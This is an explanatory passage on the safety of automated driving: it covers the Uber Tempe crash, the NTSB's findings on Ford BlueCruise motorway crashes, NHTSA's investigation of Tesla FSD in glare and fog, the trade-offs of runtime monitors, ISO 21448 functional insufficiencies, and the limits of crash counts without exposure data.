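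The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce a crash's severity.

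The place where the woman crossed and the bicycle she was pushing were more important environment factors in this crash than darkness. She became visible in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but radar and lidar, which do not need daylight, had detected her well before that. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if that many trips had passed without a fatal crash, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 trips.

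### The Volvo's own emergency brake

The XC90's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It prevented the collision in 17 variations because slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

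Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, as in the emergency-brake study's simulations with perfect perception. Its result suggests that the brakes and controller could have prevented the crash if they had received correct information. It doesn't show that the Volvo's camera would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

The results also look optimistic given the system's stated limits. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. Uber's car was travelling at about 43.6 mph when the simulated brake acted, so the full 28 mph reduction would have left it at over 15 mph.

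### Two motorway crashes with hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
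| **Speed of the Ford** | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| **Speed limit** | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| **Obstacle** | One stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| **Car ahead of the Ford** | Changed lanes quickly | Swerved around the stopped cars |
| **Braking or steering before impact** | None recorded | None recorded |
| **Deaths** | 1 | 2 |
| **NTSB's findings on the Ford driver** | Distracted by the car's screen, relied too much on automation | Impaired, probably using a phone, relied too much on automation, speeding |

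The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was probably beyond the capabilities of the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. This finding does not show how much each factor contributed. The lack of braking does not by itself show whether the sensors missed the stopped cars or the software failed to respond to them. The cars ahead may have blocked the Fords' view until they moved aside.

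The NTSB found that if the Ford in Philadelphia had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. A car on a dry road needs about 39 metres to stop from 45 mph and 91 metres from 72.4 mph, according to the stopping-distance formula given earlier.

The NTSB notes that the new US rule on automatic braking covers such scenarios, but the rule's upper limit is 62 mph. A car that could only just stop in time from that speed would hit the same obstacle at about 37 mph if it started at 72.4 mph, even if it braked without delay. NHTSA's preliminary tests, mentioned in the introduction, suggest that newer cars still have similar difficulties.

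BlueCruise relies on the driver to compensate for these limits, and uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. A brief glance at the road reset the monitoring system's distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert. The system also could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

In April, the NTSB (2026) recommended federal guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can handle. It also asked Ford to allow BlueCruise only when automatic emergency braking is on. Prosecutors have charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

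### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also requires an attentive driver. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD driver-assistance system in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance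 system*, citing Reuters, adds that the agency was checking six more crashes for a possible link.

NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

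Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this method or which cars had it.

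In July, NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request still refers to an "alleged defect", which it defines as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The definition excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Separate figures for each condition would show differences that an overall score does not show, as the test-track measurements in rain and darkness did.

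NHTSA also asked whether several public claims were accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla had until 12 August to submit its answer and could request confidentiality for parts of it. Digital Trends still described the investigation as active in October.

In November, Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the new version controls speed better in bad weather, improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, and monitors drivers less strictly in the higher-speed driving profiles. These are Tesla's own claims, and they do not show whether the system recognises a degraded view in time.

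### Runtime monitors

Tesla's degradation detection system is a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether another system is still working within its limits. If that system is outside its limits, the monitor can alert the driver, slow the vehicle or switch to a fallback controller.

As in the fog example in the introduction, a monitor may depend on the same impaired camera as the perception module. In glare, a washed-out image may look like an empty, bright road, so the module misses a car and the monitor doesn't flag the error. Testing the monitor mainly on clear images would not reveal this.

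A second type of sensor can provide a more independent check. Radar does not depend on visible light, so it may detect a vehicle that the camera misses in glare. But radar also makes mistakes, and in Tempe it first classified the woman as a vehicle. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of camera-only perception.

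Monitors also produce false alarms. Suppose visibility is seriously degraded in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. The table compares two invented settings for the same monitor.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Degraded minutes detected** | 95% | 70% |
| **Clear minutes with a false alarm** | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Correct alerts** | 9.5 | 7 |
| **False alarms** | about 100 | about 10 |
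| **Share of alerts that are correct** | 9% | 41% |

Drivers may learn to ignore the alerts at the sensitive setting because most are false, while the less sensitive setting gives them no warning in three of the ten degraded minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the counts needed to make this comparison, the alert thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data.

The TaxiNet monitor described earlier has a similar trade-off. It rejected 17.9 per cent of test images. At 20 images a second, that would mean three or four rejections every second, too many for separate alerts. Alerting only after several rejections in a row would reduce the number of alerts but delay each one.

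Delay matters because the driver needs time to react. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second. The Tempe operator looked up about a second before the crash and had barely begun to steer when the car hit the woman. The form of an alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

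### Functional insufficiencies and emergency scenes

All of these systems could be dangerous without malfunctioning. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash. ISO 26262, discussed earlier, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate.

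ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, the specification was insufficient because it did not properly cover people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and the triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. If FSD stops detecting a car in low sun, the insufficiency is in the camera system's performance and the triggering condition is the glare.

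The distinction affects how engineers fix the problem. They cannot remove glare from the road, but they can add a sensor, improve the software, reduce the car's speed or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. If they exclude it, the car must recognise the condition reliably, which again requires a runtime monitor.

The search methods described earlier look for triggering conditions in simulation. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a group of such conditions it had found on real roads. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases".

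Whether a condition counts as rare depends partly on the size of the fleet. If a vehicle encountered an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drove a million miles a week would encounter about 100 a week. NHTSA's letter describes a "clear pattern" but gives no number of incidents or miles, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about FSD's perception.

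### Crash counts without exposure data

Crash reports can show that a failure happened, but estimating how likely it is also requires exposure data, such as the number of miles driven in the same conditions. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. But the number of users was also growing. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) cites Tesla's figures of 1.04 million active FSD customers in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.74 million a year later. At a constant crash rate per customer, the number of crashes would have risen by about two-thirds. This comparison is rough because customers drive different distances and the crash count also includes the older Autopilot system.

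To find out whether a condition is dangerous, engineers need to know how much driving takes place in it. For example, if 9 of 100 crashes happen in poor visibility, they need to know what share of driving also happens in poor visibility.

| Share of miles in poor visibility | Crash rate compared with other miles |
|---|---|
| **2%** | 4.8 times as high |
| **9%** | The same |
| **15%** | 0.56 times as high |

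The same nine crashes could therefore mean that poor visibility greatly increases the risk of a crash, or that crashes are less frequent in poor visibility. Human drivers also see less in fog, so determining whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog would require crash rates for both in similar fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so those figures could give an overall crash rate for FSD but not a rate for glare.

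The crash counts may also be incomplete. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The NTSB found that Ford's data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where their information came from. A company can therefore appear less safe than another because it detects more of its crashes.

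Crash files also leave out perception failures that ended harmlessly. If FSD lost track of a vehicle in glare 1,000 times and avoided a crash in 991 cases because the driver intervened or was lucky, the files would include only the other nine. To estimate how often perception fails, engineers would need recordings of ordinary drives.
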